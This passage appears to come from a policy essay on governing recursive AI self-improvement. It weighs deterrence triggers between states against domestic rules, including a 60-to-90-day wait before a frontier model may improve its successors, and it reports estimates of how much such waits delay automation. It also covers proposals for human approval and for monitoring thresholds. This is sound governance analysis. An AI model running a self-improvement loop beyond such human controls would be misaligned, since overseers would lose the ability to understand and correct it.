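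Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a trigger can be useful without covering every other route. A threat against recursion alone leaves ordinary AI use unaffected and gives a rival a reason to choose safer methods. The trigger's failure to cover those methods matters less if they are slow enough for others to keep up.

This works only if the permitted methods are slower, which they would not be if a rival could comply by keeping one nominal researcher. Requiring people to do at least a fifth of the work would, by Amdahl's law, limit research to five times its ordinary pace, though the limit would be looser if AI could replace some of the human judgement. The most useful version of the trigger would therefore restrict how fast the loop can run, and requiring people to take part would be one way to do that.

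A state could combine a recursion trigger with most of what Mazarr recommends, including better intelligence and sturdier infrastructure. But he also wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that promise would need an exception for recursion.

### Process rules for companies

A government can restrict how its own companies use AI in research without threatening anyone abroad. In *We must pressure AI companies* (September 2026), published after several heads of state had called for control of frontier models, Brakel urged immediate limits on the companies' use of recursive self-improvement. Brakel is policy director at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. Like the recursion trigger, these limits concern what companies do with their models.

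In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a more specific rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One of the essay's five principles for American legislation is a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum because AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data.

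Under the rule, a company that had a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Regulators would not have to decide where on that spectrum assistance becomes recursion. They would need a measure of capability to decide which models had to wait, but the rule would restrict only one use of those models. The company could still use the new model for other purposes and continue its research with the old one.

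In Ord's terms, the wait would lengthen each generation of AI researchers. If a training run takes three months and each new model starts work on its successor immediately, a company can complete four generations a year. A 90-day wait would reduce that to two.

The effect on overall progress would probably be smaller, because older models and people would keep working. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the wait would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The difference suggests that the wait would add very roughly one and a half to three months between the two milestones, when a rival state would be trying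 to respond.

Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) links the shorter period to pressure from investors and competitors. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the take-off, it would delay the same two milestones by about two weeks and four weeks respectively.

Other proposals would treat some forms of self-improvement more strictly than others. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI starts building itself") is the Chinese commentary that proposes five levels of regulation. It would also separate the stages of the loop so that no single system could complete them all, and would require human approval for every major change before deployment.

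The Institute for Security and Technology is working on where to draw such distinctions. When it launched its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* in August, with an $875,000 grant and the Future of Life Institute as a partner, it noted that nobody had agreed on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, joint action or a pause. The initiative aims to identify risk thresholds, design ways to monitor systems and escalate concerns, and write guidance with developers. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine development from true self-improvement, and which configurations need stronger safeguards. Specialists who work with the companies are still looking for these distinctions, so rival governments are unlikely to agree on them already.

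### Why a threat between states needs more justification

A government already has authority over the companies on its territory. It can send inspectors, apply the same rule to every company and change the rule if it works badly. If it wrongly makes a company wait, the company loses some weeks of research, whereas wrongly sabotaging another country's data centre may start a war.

Domestic law also gives the accused company a chance to reply. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking dangerous models, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the power to block models but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because people know so little about assessing the risks. Those judgements would be even harder for a foreign government with less evidence. The target of covert sabotage also has no chance to object beforehand.

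Under Amodei's plan, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), companies that complied with the rules would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. The people harmed could seek compensation in court, but a country that lost a harmless project to foreign sabotage would be much less likely to get any.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state seeking total dominance is the coercive party and that sabotage in response is self-defence. This is persuasive if the rival is close to dominance, but less so if it has only skipped a waiting period or removed its last human researcher, since neither act harms anyone by itself. The United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how long before an attack a state may use force.

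Domestic rules could still help states agree on what to deter. A government that let its own companies run recursions would have trouble persuading others that a foreign recursion justified sabotage. But a wait that binds only one country uses up part of that country's lead, and a two-month wait would use up a third of a six-month lead. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would probably require an agreement with Beijing. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety, while keeping the export controls that limit China's supply of chips.
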